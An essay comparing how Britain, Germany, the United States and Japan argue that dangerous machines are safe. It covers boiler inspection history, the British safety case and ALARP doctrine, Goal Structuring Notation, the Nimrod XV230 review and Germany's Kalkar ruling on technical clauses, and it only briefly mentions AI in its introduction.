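# National engineering traditions and how the safety of AI is argued

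## What it means to argue that a machine is safe

Engineers and regulators usually have to decide whether a dangerous machine is safe enough before they can know. An aircraft or a reactor may run for years without an accident and still contain a fault that will one day kill people, so the decision rests on an argument. Countries differ in the kind of argument they accept. In Britain the operator has to present a reasoned case that the machine is safe. German makers show that their machines conform to recognised technique. American regulators combine detailed rules with risk calculation and leave much to liability in the courts. Japanese firms follow ministry standards that industry has helped set. All four countries now have to judge whether self-driving cars and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) are safe enough.

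### The parts of a safety argument

A safety argument is the reasoning that links evidence about a system to the claim that it is safe enough. The steam boiler is a convenient example because its main hazard is simple: the pressure inside may burst the shell.

Suppose a mill owner claims that a boiler will not burst at 60 pounds per square inch over the next year. The claim covers one machine, one use and one period. The owner's evidence is a measurement of the plates and the maker's figure for the strength of the iron. The reasoning from this evidence to the claim starts with the formula for a thin cylindrical shell, in which the stress in the metal equals the pressure times the radius, divided by the thickness of the plate. With a radius of 36 inches and plates three-eighths of an inch thick, the stress is 5,760 pounds per square inch. If the iron breaks at 40,000 pounds per square inch,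 the boiler has a safety factor of about seven.

The formula alone does not establish the claim. Riveted joints are weaker than the plate, and rust that removes half the plate's thickness halves the margin. The calculation also depends on nobody raising the pressure. Bartrip notes in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* that attendants quite often put bricks on safety valves to raise it, and that one factory inspector knew of a twelve-year-old boy in complete charge of boilers.

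Someone must also set a threshold, which may be a number (a margin of at least five, say), a comparison with good practice, or an official's judgement. The duty holder, the person or company legally responsible for safety, normally has to make the argument, and an inspector, an insurer or a court judges it. Who bears the burden of proof matters most in doubtful cases. If a boiler's records are missing, for example, it stays shut down when the owner must show that it is sound, but can keep running when an inspector must show that it is dangerous.

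Nineteenth-century boiler owners rarely wrote any of this down, but modern safety engineers often do, in a document called an assurance case. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a structured argument to communicate confidence that a complex system will be acceptably safe in its intended context. Third parties often rely on assurance cases when they approve a system. The best-known kind is the safety case, which is now central to British regulation.

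### Four answers to exploding boilers

British boilers of the eighteenth century seldom worked above 10 pounds per square inch. High-pressure designs passed 30 soon after 1800, and deaths from explosions followed. Bartrip reproduces parliamentary figures that record 2 explosions and 3 deaths in the first decade of the nineteenth century, and 483 explosions and 710 deaths in the 1860s. The early counts are almost certainly too low, but deaths also rose faster than the horsepower of stationary engines between about 1840 and 1869.

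For most of this period the only official inquiry was the coroner's inquest, held only if someone had died. Juries knew little about boilers and almost always returned a verdict of accidental death. The engineer William Fairbairn, a frequent expert witness, complained that owners often read the verdict as permission to go on as before. On 23 January 1855 Fairbairn and 271 steam users formally established an inspection association in Manchester. Its engineers examined members' boilers and gave advice, but the members remained responsible for them. Fairbairn wanted to make boilers safer and also to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". From 1859 insurance companies sold inspection together with a policy, and in 1864 their competition pushed the association into accepting financial liability for the boilers it inspected.

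Parliament came close to making boiler inspection compulsory. A bill of 1869 would have put all boilers under inspection by the Board of Trade, the ministry for commerce, but its sponsors withdrew it after the inspection companies lobbied against it. In 1871 a select committee rejected compulsory inspection, partly for fear that it would weaken the user's sense of responsibility. The committee preferred to place the burden of proof on the user, who would have to show after an explosion that the cause had been beyond his control, but Parliament did not enact that either. The *Boiler Explosions Act 1882* provided only for inquiries. Under section 5 of the text in the Irish Statute Book, owners or users had to notify the Board of Trade within 24 hours of an explosion, and the Board could then investigate.

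It is hard to judge how well private inspection worked. Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industry, reports that in 1896 only one of the 44 explosions that the Manchester association had recorded over the past year involved a member's boiler. But the owners who paid for inspection were probably the careful ones, as a witness had suggested to the select committee. In 1870 fewer than 20,000 boilers were independently inspected, at most a fifth of the national total. The 1882 Act also explains little of the fall in deaths, which had begun about 1870, when makers were replacing wrought iron with stronger mild steel.

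Before unification, the German states had different rules for steam boilers. Prussia had required approval of boilers since 1831 and official inspections since 1856, while the more liberal state of Baden had no inspections, according to the history site Meile der Innovationen. In 1865 a boiler exploded at a brewery in Mannheim, in Baden, killing one man and injuring four. The article *150th anniversary of the foundation of TÜV* lists the causes as low water, excessive pressure and poor maintenance, which regular inspection might have caught. Twenty-two Baden entrepreneurs founded a society in Mannheim on 6 January 1866 to inspect and insure boilers. They based its voluntary inspections on the English model, according to the Deutschlandmuseum's *Origin of the TÜV*.

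The Deutschlandmuseum credits the society's success with ending state inspections, but inspection remained a public task. Businessmen in Elberfeld and Barmen founded a similar association in 1872, and the state soon entrusted it with official safety inspections, according to the collections database museum-digital. A private body of engineers, paid for by owners, thus exercised public authority, an arrangement with no British counterpart. By 1900 Germany had 28 such associations, whose 273 engineers monitored 89,000 boilers, according to TÜV NORD, one of the inspection companies that grew out of them.

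The American boiler code followed a much larger disaster. In March 1905 an old standby boiler exploded at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015) quotes a manager of the Hartford Steam Boiler company, who blamed "a defect that was impossible to discover". If the manager was right, careful operation and inspection could not have saved the factory, and makers had to change how they built boilers.

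Massachusetts passed an act on the operation and inspection of boilers in 1907, over manufacturers' objections to government interference. Its five-man Board of Boiler Rules published the state's boiler laws in 1908, according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*. One rule, cited in ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*, limited cast-iron boilers to a working pressure of 25 pounds per square inch. In 1911 ASME's president, who headed a boiler company, proposed a code for wider use. Volunteers from manufacturers, users and government agencies wrote it, and the first edition, dated 1914, came out in 1915 as a book of 114 small pages.

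Japan took longest to reach a national rule. *安全関係の特別規則の趣旨と概要、統合の可能性* (浅田 [Asada], 2020), a study of Japan's special safety rules, begins with an 1870 boiler explosion on an American steamship at a Tokyo wharf, which reportedly killed 47 people. A factory bill of 1897 would have made boiler inspection compulsory, but small and medium-sized employers opposed it so strongly that the government never brought it before parliament. The Factory Act of 1911 left out the inspection requirement. Prefectures made their own rules instead, and a boiler that met one prefecture's rules might not meet another's.

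The pressure for uniformity came largely from industry. In February 1931 a council of factory associations, boiler makers, insurers and prefectural authorities petitioned the Home Ministry for a single standard. The ministry issued an ordinance on 9 April 1935, in force from 1 May, as an independent order with no delegating statute. An owner now needed the prefectural governor's permission to install a boiler. The boiler had to pass one inspection before installation and another afterwards, and the certificate lasted a year. For renewal, an owner could substitute an inspection by a designated insurer. A national construction standard covered materials, design and the calculation of strength. Much of this survives. According to 井村 (Imura)'s commentary on the present law, *労働安全衛生法第37条から第41条の逐条解説*, boiler makers still need a permit, which officials may grant only if the design meets the minister's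 standard, and they must file their strength calculations with the application.

### Prescriptive rules and goal-setting regulation

The Massachusetts limit of 25 pounds is a prescriptive rule, which specifies what people must build or do. Goal-setting regulation specifies the safety outcome and leaves the duty holder to choose and justify the means. A goal-setting boiler law might require only that the owner prevent explosions so far as practicable and be able to show how.

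The choice between prescriptive rules and goal-setting depends heavily on who knows most about the machine. A prescriptive rule makes sense if its writers understand the hazard at least as well as the builders do, and if the machines are alike enough for one rule to fit. Boilers nearly met both conditions by 1908, after a century of explosions. Goal-setting makes sense if the builder or operator knows the machine best and will use that knowledge honestly. It also needs a regulator who can recognise a bad argument, which is much harder than checking whether a machine complies with a rule.

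Both assumptions had defenders in Victorian Britain. In 1869 Henry Hiller of the National Boiler Insurance Company, who had a commercial interest in the question, warned that a government code "would most severely interfere with progressive improvements" in boilers. Robert Baker, a factory inspector, doubted whether one engine man in ten understood the pressure at which he was working. Both could be right, because the best makers may know more than any official while the ordinary user knows far less.

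Rae and McDermid (2012), in *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, treat the dispute as one between two worldviews, the assumptions and expectations that lead people to prefer one form of regulation. They ask whether the preference is entirely subjective or whether evidence could favour either side. They reach no definitive conclusion, but they indicate how researchers might find such evidence. They argue that goal-setting brings benefits if its worldview holds and pitfalls if it does not. The boiler record suggests why proof is hard to find. British deaths fell without compulsory inspection, but materials, workmanship and private inspection were changing at the same time, and there is no way to test what would have happened under a different law.

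Every country mixes the two approaches. The British Parliament left factory boilers unregulated, but it had already regulated boilers on trains and passenger steamships. Japan's current permit system is prescriptive in form, but the maker's strength calculation is a small safety argument about a particular design.

### What a national engineering tradition is

Historians use the terms national engineering tradition, style and culture for a lasting pattern in what a country's engineers accept as sound knowledge and in their place in society. Downey and Lucena (2004) review this work in *Knowledge and Professional Identity in Engineering* and link the two through professional identity, since what counts as engineering knowledge depends partly on who counts as an engineer. British engineers trained through apprenticeship and valued practical experience. German engineers sought status through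 technical education and later through precise, high-quality products, which Germans came to see as national achievements. American engineers understood progress as greater material comfort for the general population. The review has no case study of Japan.

Downey and Lucena (2005), in *Engineering Cultures*, warn against the kind of determinism that would deduce the boiler laws directly from these portraits. In their account, a national culture is a set of expectations that engineers have to respond to, but which they may accept, resist or change. Engineers within one country may also differ from each other more than they differ from engineers abroad. Downey and Lucena call it "grossly misleading" to claim that countries have separate cultures which shape their engineers uniformly.

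The history of boiler inspection gives reason to doubt explanations based on national tradition alone. The German states of Prussia and Baden took opposite courses, and the Mannheim society that later Germans celebrated as the origin of technical inspection had copied an English idea. Interests also explain much of what a cultural explanation would attribute to tradition. The chairman of the British select committee that rejected compulsory inspection sat on the committee of the Manchester association, and Japanese industry requested in 1931 roughly what Japanese employers had blocked in 1897. Separating the effects of tradition from those of law and interests requires comparative studies designed for that purpose.

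| Country | Duty | Threshold | Form of argument | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1882 | Owner or user reports an explosion | No general technical limit in the Act | Inquiry into causes after the event; voluntary inspection before it | Board of Trade; insurer or association for those who paid |
| Germany, by 1900 | Owner submits the boiler to inspection | Boiler's condition satisfies the inspecting engineer | Regular expert inspection | Inspection association, in some places with state authority |
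| United States, Massachusetts from 1908 | Maker and owner follow the boiler rules | Written limits, such as 25 pounds per square inch for cast iron | Conformity with the rule | Inspectors under state law |
| Japan, 1935 | Owner obtains a permit and a yearly certificate | National construction standard | Permit application and successive inspections | Prefectural governor; designated insurer for some renewals |

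## The British safety case and the duty behind it

Parliament never gave boiler users the burden of proof that the select committee of 1871 had proposed, but it later placed a similar one on mine owners and, in 1974, on every employer. British employers must now make work safe "so far as is reasonably practicable", and an employer who is prosecuted must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. In the most hazardous industries, operators must also make their argument in advance in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

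### The meaning of "reasonably practicable"

The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road, a passage miners used to get about underground. According to CASCAIDr's 2017 summary of *Edwards v National Coal Board*, this duty was absolute, and an owner who breached it could escape civil liability only by proving that it had not been reasonably practicable to prevent the breach. The Court of Appeal had to decide what "reasonably practicable" meant after a miner died in a road that the National Coal Board, which ran the nationalised mines, had supported with timber along only half its length.

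In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner has a defence only if the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk, so large that the risk is trivial by comparison. The Board lost because making the rest of the road safe would have required little sacrifice compared with the danger to life.

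The word "gross" makes this stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit test, under which the owner could skip any precaution that cost more than the harm it prevented. Engineers call the standard ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". The duty holder must keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Regulators later added numerical limits.

The defence succeeded in *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), where a roof fall had killed a miner. The fall was caused by a rare geological condition that nobody knew how to detect beforehand. The owner could have propped every roof, but the House of Lords held that this was not reasonably practicable. Lord Reid pointed out that the danger was very rare, that the props would have been costly and far from fully effective, and that they might have given miners a false sense of security.

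Judges have also disagreed about the test itself. The UK Supreme Court considered it again in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group* (2011), in which a textile worker had lost hearing from noise of 86 decibels, below the limit of 90 in the official code of practice. The Court of Appeal had treated safety as absolute and had required the employer to show "at least a substantial disproportion" between cost and risk. Lord Mance rejected both points. He said that safety depends on the knowledge and standards of the time, and that requiring disproportion was "an unjustified gloss" on words that require an employer only to do what is reasonably practicable. His remark on disproportion was not needed to decide the case, which concerned the older Factories Act 1961, and British safety regulators have continued to apply gross disproportion.

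In the same litigation, two of the employers were liable in negligence from 1985, five years before the others, because their managers had understood the risk sooner. The trial judge conceded that it was "not attractive" for firms that took noise seriously to be worse off than ignorant ones. This creates an awkward incentive, because a company that looks hard for hazards may produce evidence later used against it.

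### From detailed rules to a general duty

In May 1970 the government appointed a committee to review the law on safety at work. Its chairman, Lord Robens, had run the National Coal Board since 1960. According to *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022), the committee reported in 1972 that about 1,000 people a year were dying at work and half a million were being injured. The law consisted of nine main groups of statutes and nearly 500 subordinate instruments, and in England alone five government departments and seven inspectorates enforced it. A new regulation took five years on average to get from first draft to final form, and one took fifteen.

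The committee concluded that there was "too much law of the wrong type". Because people thought of safety as detailed rules imposed from outside, they had become apathetic about it, and the committee called apathy the most important single reason for accidents at work. It held that responsibility lay primarily with "those who create the risks and those who work with them". Opponents of compulsory boiler inspection had argued much the same a century earlier.

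One of the committee's best-known figures was that only one in six accidents reported under the Factories Act involved a breach of a specific regulation. This may mean that the rules addressed the wrong hazards, or equally that they worked where they applied, since the figure leaves out accidents that the rules prevented. The old system also had a respectable record. According to figures from the chief inspector of factories, cited by Sirrs (2015), the death rate among factory workers in the 1960s was about a quarter of its level in the first decade of the century.

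The trade unions' national body, the TUC, wanted more inspectors and heavier fines, but according to Sirrs, whom Ashton quotes, the committee quickly dismissed this view. Robens was a controversial choice. In 1966 a Coal Board waste tip had collapsed on the Welsh village of Aberfan, and the tribunal that investigated was highly critical of both the Board and its chairman, Robens. The political scientist Iain McLean later called his appointment to the safety committee "beyond satire". Even so, the TUC and the employers' federation jointly urged the government to legislate.

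The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* turned the committee's approach into law. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of employees so far as is reasonably practicable, and section 3 extends the protection to other people the business may endanger. Breach is a crime, and under section 40 the accused must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

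In February 1975 an MP asked the government to reverse the burden of proof, which criminal law rarely places on the accused. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, replying that defendants "will already have considered" what precautions were practicable as part of their statutory duty (Hansard, 18 February 1975). The law thus assumes that a competent employer has a safety argument ready before anything goes wrong.

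### The European Commission's challenge

Other European governments did not necessarily see the British formula as strict. A European directive of 1989 gave employers a duty to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work", without limiting that duty to what was practicable. Britain and Ireland had asked for such a limit during the negotiations, without success. In 1997 the European Commission began proceedings against Britain for keeping the limit in its own law, and in 2005 it took the matter to court.

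In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), the Commission argued before the European Court of Justice that an employer is responsible for any harm that work causes, except in unforeseeable or exceptional circumstances that the directive lists. It said the British clause let employers escape responsibility by proving that a precaution would have been grossly disproportionate in money, time or trouble. It also said the clause made safety depend on cost, although the directive's preamble warned against subordinating safety to "purely economic considerations".

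Britain replied that its employers were automatically guilty unless they could prove a narrow defence, and that courts ignored the employer's finances when judging that defence. It added that criminal penalties deter better than damages, which companies can insure against, and that Britain had long had one of the lowest numbers of workplace accidents among the member states. The accident record was weak support for this clause, since many other things affect accident figures.

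The Commission lost on both parts of its complaint. The Court held that the directive does not oblige member states to make employers liable without fault. It also held that the Commission had failed to prove that the clause narrowed the employer's duty to prevent harm. The Commission had conceded that this duty does not require a workplace free of all risk, and that an employer may sometimes judge a risk too small to need any measures. It therefore had to explain what the duty did require, and the Court found its explanation insufficient.

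Britain won on narrow grounds. The Court dismissed the action because the Commission, which had the burden of proof, had not proved its case. The Court did not approve the gross disproportion test in general or settle how much weight an employer may give to cost.

### How safety cases spread

The 1974 Act requires employers to be able to justify their precautions, but it does not require most of them to submit the justification for approval. The requirement to submit one developed separately, in industries where one accident could kill many people. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, reviewed its history in six British industries. The nuclear industry came first. A reactor fire at Windscale in 1957 led to a licensing law in 1959, which Parliament revised as the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. Applicants for a licence had to produce a safety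 case. When the state electricity company later proposed building an American type of reactor, a public inquiry opened in 1983 and examined the proposal for almost two years, largely on the basis of the safety case for its construction.

Safety cases spread to offshore oil after the industry's worst accident, in July 1988, when explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that operators prepare safety cases, and the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 made them compulsory. Cullen held that a safety case should mainly assure the operators themselves that they had been systematic and thorough, and only secondarily satisfy the regulator.

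Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, makes a related point about Piper Alpha and the Clapham rail crash of the same year. The operators had failed to show that they had considered safety systematically, though they were not wholly ignorant of it and had standards to follow. This complaint differs from the one behind the American boiler code, where a disaster led engineers to write better rules.

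The change had causes besides accidents. Railway safety cases became compulsory in 1994, as the government was breaking up and privatising British Rail. The company in charge of the track had to review the train operators' safety cases, which forced separate businesses to share information that one organisation had previously held. From 1996, a revised procurement standard made safety cases an essential part of buying military equipment.

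### From hazards to an approved case

A safety case begins with its scope. Almost anything is dangerous in the wrong setting (Kelly gives the example of a house brick), so its writers specify the version of the system, how people will use it and for how long, and what they have left out, such as sabotage. They then identify the hazards and record them in a hazard log. For an oil platform, the log might include a gas leak near a source of ignition.

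For each hazard, the engineers estimate how likely it is and how bad the result would be, then choose measures to reduce the risk. Against the gas leak, they might fit better seals, which make a leak less likely, or a blast wall, which limits the damage. They then assess the residual risk, which is what remains after the required measures have been taken. If it is so high that society would not accept it under any circumstances, the system is not allowed to operate. If it is negligible, nothing more is necessary. Most of the argument concerns risks between these two levels, which the operator may accept only if they are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

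The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the main British safety regulator, advises operators to start with their industry's good practice. If they claim that the cost of a further measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit, they should support the claim with a quantitative cost-benefit analysis, but even then the analysis only supplements expert judgement. A goal-setting regime therefore still relies on standards, but an operator may depart from them with a good enough reason.

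Automatic Train Protection can stop a train when the driver does not. British Rail decided against fitting it across the whole network after a cost-benefit analysis found that the costs far outweighed the benefits. Critics objected that this reasoning treats a preventable accident as acceptable. Their objection is especially strong when the victims are neighbours of a plant and had no part in its work. Yet any limit on spending leaves some accidents unprevented. The advantage of ALARP is that the operator has to decide openly and give reasons.

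The engineers next have to connect their evidence to the claim that the system is safe. Kelly reviewed a number of safety cases and found that authors often neglected this step. They supplied hundreds of pages of analysis and left the reader to guess how it supported the conclusion. Evidence may concern the product itself, such as test results, or the development process, such as the engineers' training and methods. Engineers generally regard process evidence as weaker, because a careful team can still build something dangerous.

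The regulator, often with the help of independent assessors, then examines the case and can withhold permission to operate. Nuclear inspectors work from published assessment principles. They expect a case to be intelligible, valid, complete, evidential, robust, integrated, balanced and forward looking, and they have found common shortcomings under each of these headings. Sujan and colleagues note that the criteria for accepting a case are poorly defined in several other industries. Arguments also differ from case to case, so understaffed regulators struggle to build expertise. Outsiders can rarely help, because most safety cases are confidential.

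Even after approval, the operator has to revise the safety case when the equipment, its use or the knowledge of its hazards changes. This is hard to sustain. Safety reports in the petrochemical industry often run to several hundred pages, and if a company hires consultants to write a standard one, its own staff learn little about the plant.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) to make the reasoning in a safety argument visible. A GSN diagram starts with a claim at the top and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can directly support each one. Kelly, one of its developers, illustrates it with the control system of an industrial press. The main danger is that the press closes on the operator's hand, and it can no longer stop once its travel passes the "point of no return".

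| Element | Usual shape | Function | Example from Kelly's press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | States a claim | The control system's logic is free of faults |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Explains how the claim is divided | Argue that the software excludes every identified hazard |
| Context | Rounded box | Fixes what the claim refers to | The list of identified software hazards |
| Solution | Circle | Refers to evidence | Results of tests aimed at the hazards |

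The top goal in this example is that the control system's logic is free of faults. Two strategies support it. The first is to argue that the system meets all its safety requirements, such as the requirement that the press abort its movement if the operator releases the controls before the point of no return. The second is to argue that the engineers have excluded every hazard they identified in the software. A goal under this second strategy is that, after the point of no return, the press can close unintentionally only if a component fails.

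Two pieces of evidence support that last goal. The first is a fault tree, an analysis that starts from an accident (here, a hand trapped because of a wrong command) and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The second is a set of tests in which engineers tried to provoke the hazard. The goal needs no further division, so the branch ends here.

A reviewer can now question each link separately. The fault tree may be wrong, or there may be too few tests. The most important question is whether the context box lists every hazard, because the second strategy depends on that list. If nobody thought of a hazard, the diagram can look complete while the press is still dangerous.

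Kelly reports that companies using GSN, on projects such as the Eurofighter aircraft and an extension of the London Underground, understood their arguments better and agreed on them faster. This is encouraging, but the evidence is users' testimony reported by one of GSN's developers, and it is about communication rather than accidents.

Civil aircraft are a useful comparison because their makers normally certify software without a safety case. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) describes three ways to assure the software that controls an aircraft's wheel brakes. Engineers could build a GSN argument that the software performs its intended function safely. They could keep a detailed hazard log showing that every risk is low or tolerable. Or they could follow DO-178C, the aviation industry's guidelines for airborne software, and submit the records it calls for. With the hazard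 log or DO-178C, the argument that the software is safe remains implicit.

To compare them, Habli and colleagues would observe and interview the engineers to see how well they understood how software failures could contribute to a hazard. The researchers would then count software-related safety events over five years of operation. Their two plausible hypotheses are that a clearer and more rigorous argument would make very little difference for wheel brakes on a piloted commercial aircraft, but would reduce safety events for software that steers an unmanned aircraft along the ground by itself. Under a model that the Ministry of Defence published in 2007, more novel problems and solutions likewise require more extensive argument and evidence. Guidelines contain lessons from earlier systems, and those lessons may not fit a new one.

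### The loss of Nimrod XV230

In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, over Afghanistan with all fourteen people on board, even though the Nimrod had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, published his findings in 2009, and they remain the most serious criticism of British practice.

According to Sujan and colleagues, Haddon-Cave examined in detail the ALARP judgements of the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team, its suppliers and its independent advisers, and questioned whether they had fully understood the principle. He criticised how people had built safety cases and how independent assessors had checked them. He also held that a "tick-box" approach, completing safety cases just to comply, had contributed to poor safety.

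Sujan and colleagues describe how this happens in defence more generally. A safety case becomes a paper exercise when the equipment's operators and maintainers take no part in it, when managers put their effort into maintaining the argument instead of the system, or when the organisation does not let the case change what it does. The Ministry was also customer, operator, regulator and owner at once, and gave these roles too little organisational support. An organisation in that position has good reason to accept a favourable argument about equipment it already uses.

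This was the opposite of what Cullen had intended, because the document was more for gaining approval than for understanding. Three years before the crash, Kelly had warned that a company can have a document called a safety case that contains no compelling argument. Better notation alone would not prevent this, because a diagram can present a weak argument clearly. Haddon-Cave found good examples as well as poor ones, and the Ministry continued to require safety cases.

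### The evidence that safety cases work

Sujan and colleagues found that British industries adopted safety cases because it seemed obviously better to state one's reasoning than to leave it implicit, not because studies had shown that safety cases prevent accidents. Apart from mostly academic case studies and anecdotal reports from industry, they found no empirical evidence that regulation with safety cases is more effective than regulation without them. Airborne civil aviation does not require safety cases and has extremely low accident rates. An official review of the rules for major chemical hazards, which do require them, found no direct evidence that the rules had reduced the risk of accidents.

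The railway record is more favourable but hard to interpret. One study found that the rate of significant train accidents kept falling through privatisation, although many critics expected the break-up of the network to make it more dangerous. Safety cases may have helped, but they arrived together with new owners and new management, and the decline had already begun, so their effect cannot be isolated from these figures. A study of the oil and gas industry in Australia and New Zealand reported that safety cases were still accepted there as the most effective approach, despite shortcomings in practice. This professional opinion is some evidence for safety cases, but the same kind of opinion supported the Nimrod safety case.

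Five years later, Habli and colleagues, from the York group that did much to develop the method, similarly concluded that the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. The main review of the effectiveness of safety cases relied on earlier literature and interviews with practitioners. A company that spends money on a safety case also has less for other safety work, so a useless safety case could leave people worse off even if it did no harm itself. Some engineers would rather spend the money on following detailed, industry-specific standards. Habli and colleagues also take seriously the risk of confirmation bias, which the American engineer Nancy Leveson has raised.

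Their defence is that most safety activities have no better evidence behind them. Serious accidents are rare, companies keep their data confidential, and no company will develop the same aircraft twice to compare two methods of assurance. The weak evidence for safety cases therefore doesn't show that they have no benefit. They could plausibly help, because writing an argument may lead engineers to notice contradictions and understand their system better. Habli and colleagues suggest asking under what conditions safety cases do better than the alternatives, and studying how they change what engineers do.

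This defence is fair, but it applies equally to prescriptive rules, so it gives no reason to prefer either regime. The clearest practical difference is that the British system requires the regulator to judge a new argument each time. The legal scholar Rena Steinzor argued in 2011 that the American petrochemical industry should not adopt that system, because the industry's regulator lacked the resources to review the cases.

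## German conformity with recognised technique

German regulators seldom have to judge a safety argument from scratch. The engineer normally shows that a machine conforms to technical rules that the profession already accepts, and officials and courts then presume that it is safe enough. The statutes themselves often leave the technical detail open, although from outside the system looks like regulation by detailed prescription. They state what the law protects and use a technical clause, a phrase such as "state of the art", to tie the legal duty to current engineering knowledge. Standards supply the detail, and engineers may depart from them but then have to prove more.

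### Danger and residual risk

The German constitution obliges the state to protect life. Kersten (2012), in *A Farewell to Residual Risk*, explains that this duty extends to threats from scientific and technological progress. The constitution also protects the freedom to do research, practise a profession and use one's property. People who develop risky machines are exercising those freedoms, so a state that banned every risk would violate them.

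The Federal Constitutional Court separates danger, an unacceptable risk that the state must avert, from residual risk, which citizens have to bear. A neighbour who sues to stop a plant must therefore do more than show that an accident is conceivable.

British engineers also use the term "residual risk", but in a safety case they may still have to reduce that risk under the ALARP test. In German law, the duty to do more ends at residual risk, so it matters a great deal which measures the law requires.

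### The Kalkar decision

In December 1972 officials granted the first construction permit for a fast breeder, a reactor that produces plutonium fuel as it runs, at Kalkar in North Rhine-Westphalia. The owner of a farm less than a mile away sued to have the permit revoked. Section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act allowed officials to license a reactor only if the applicant took every precaution necessary in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. The state's higher administrative court thought that parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous machine, and it referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

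The Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) upheld the Act. The judges agreed that only parliament could decide whether Germany should use nuclear energy, because the decision affected every citizen's freedom and living conditions. But parliament had made that decision in the Act, and it did not have to define the technical requirements too. It could use an open phrase and let agencies and, in a dispute, courts decide what it meant.

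The Court described three technical clauses, each more demanding than the last, and so brought some order to the roughly forty such phrases that German law contained. The definitions in the table follow *Technische Regeln im Spannungsfeld zwischen Selbstverwaltung und gesetzlichen Vorgaben* (2005), an article in energie | wasser-praxis, the journal of the German gas and water association (DVGW).

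| Technical clause | What the engineer has to show | Role of cost | Usual author of the detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised technical rules | Prevailing opinion among those concerned holds that the method achieves the legal aim, and it has proved itself in practice or soon will | Counts in judging what is proportionate | Private associations |
| State of the art | The method is advanced, and the prevailing opinion of leading experts is that it secures the legal aim | Secondary in some areas | Public committees or authorities |
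| State of science and technology | The method is among the most advanced, and leading experts consider it necessary on the newest defensible findings | None in averting danger; precaution also comes before cost | Public committees or authorities |

Suppose a company has to satisfy each clause for a steam boiler. Under the first, it can cite the formula and safety margin that most boiler engineers use. Under the second, it may also need a newer method of finding cracks if leading experts rely on it, even if most workshops do not yet own the equipment. Under the third, if recent research suggests that the steel becomes brittle in a way no standard covers, the company must also address that risk. If nobody has yet developed the necessary precaution, the company cannot satisfy the third clause.

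The first clause is the easiest to apply, because an official or judge only has to find out what most practising engineers think. But as the Court noted, majority opinion lags behind new technology. The "state of the art" clause avoids this delay but makes the facts harder to establish, since a method can qualify before the profession has generally accepted it.

The farmer's case had raised the opposite worry, that open wording leaves citizens unprotected. The Court answered that rigid rules would be a "regression at the expense of safety". For example, if parliament had written the thickness of a reactor's containment wall into the Act and later research had shown it should be thicker, an operator with the old wall would still have complied with the law. Under the open clause, officials must keep adjusting their demands to new knowledge, and the Court thought them better equipped for this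 than parliament. It called the result "dynamic protection of fundamental rights". The judges accepted some legal uncertainty because they saw the alternatives as impractical regulations or none at all.

This is a good argument against a fixed rule that also limits what officials may demand. It is weaker against a fixed minimum, because parliament could set one and still let the open clause require more. Lord Robens's committee had also criticised detailed rules six years earlier, but it relied on the people who created the risk, whereas the German judges relied on officials and expert opinion.

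The Court also ruled on how much risk could remain. The Act did not permit a reactor to cause any damage, but officials could license one without absolute certainty that it never would. An accident had to be as unlikely as possible, and the more serious the potential harm, the less likely it had to be. The judges left the executive to decide which risks were acceptable.

They added that parliament might have to reconsider its decision if circumstances changed. In 2010 parliament had allowed nuclear plants to produce more electricity than an earlier phase-out agreement permitted. After the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, it ordered eight reactors to shut at once and the rest in stages until the end of 2022. Kersten reports that an official ethics commission thought the risks had not changed, but more people now saw them as real, partly because the accident had happened in a country as technically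 advanced as Japan. He also notes the paradox of calling a risk too great to bear and then accepting it for another ten years. Deciding what counts as residual risk is in part a political matter that engineering knowledge alone cannot settle.

### Disasters of apocalyptic scale

In 2010 the Constitutional Court applied the same principles to experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. It considered what the state must do if scientific progress might cause a disaster of "apocalyptic" magnitude. The Court answered that, according to current scientific and technological knowledge, such a disaster must be "effectively eliminated" or "completely ruled out" (Kersten translates the answer both ways).

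Because the second translation refers to current knowledge, scientists have to show only that nothing now known gives a reason to expect the disaster. They don't have to prove that it will never happen, which nobody could do, and a later discovery could reopen the question. Kersten reads the test as allowing a residual risk in theory, but requiring that the chance of its happening be effectively eliminated. This is the limit of the Kalkar principle, under which the tolerable probability falls as the possible harm grows.

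### From the statute to the pipe

Most products are far less dangerous than a reactor, and for most of them the lowest of the three clauses is enough. A gas pipeline is a typical case. According to energie | wasser-praxis, the Energy Industry Act requires companies to build and run energy installations so that they are technically safe, and to follow the generally recognised technical rules. The Act gives no wall thickness or test pressure, but it presumes compliance if a gas installation follows the rules of the DVGW. For electrical installations, it names the rules of the VDE, the electrical engineers' association. For many other products, the standards come from DIN, the German standards institute.

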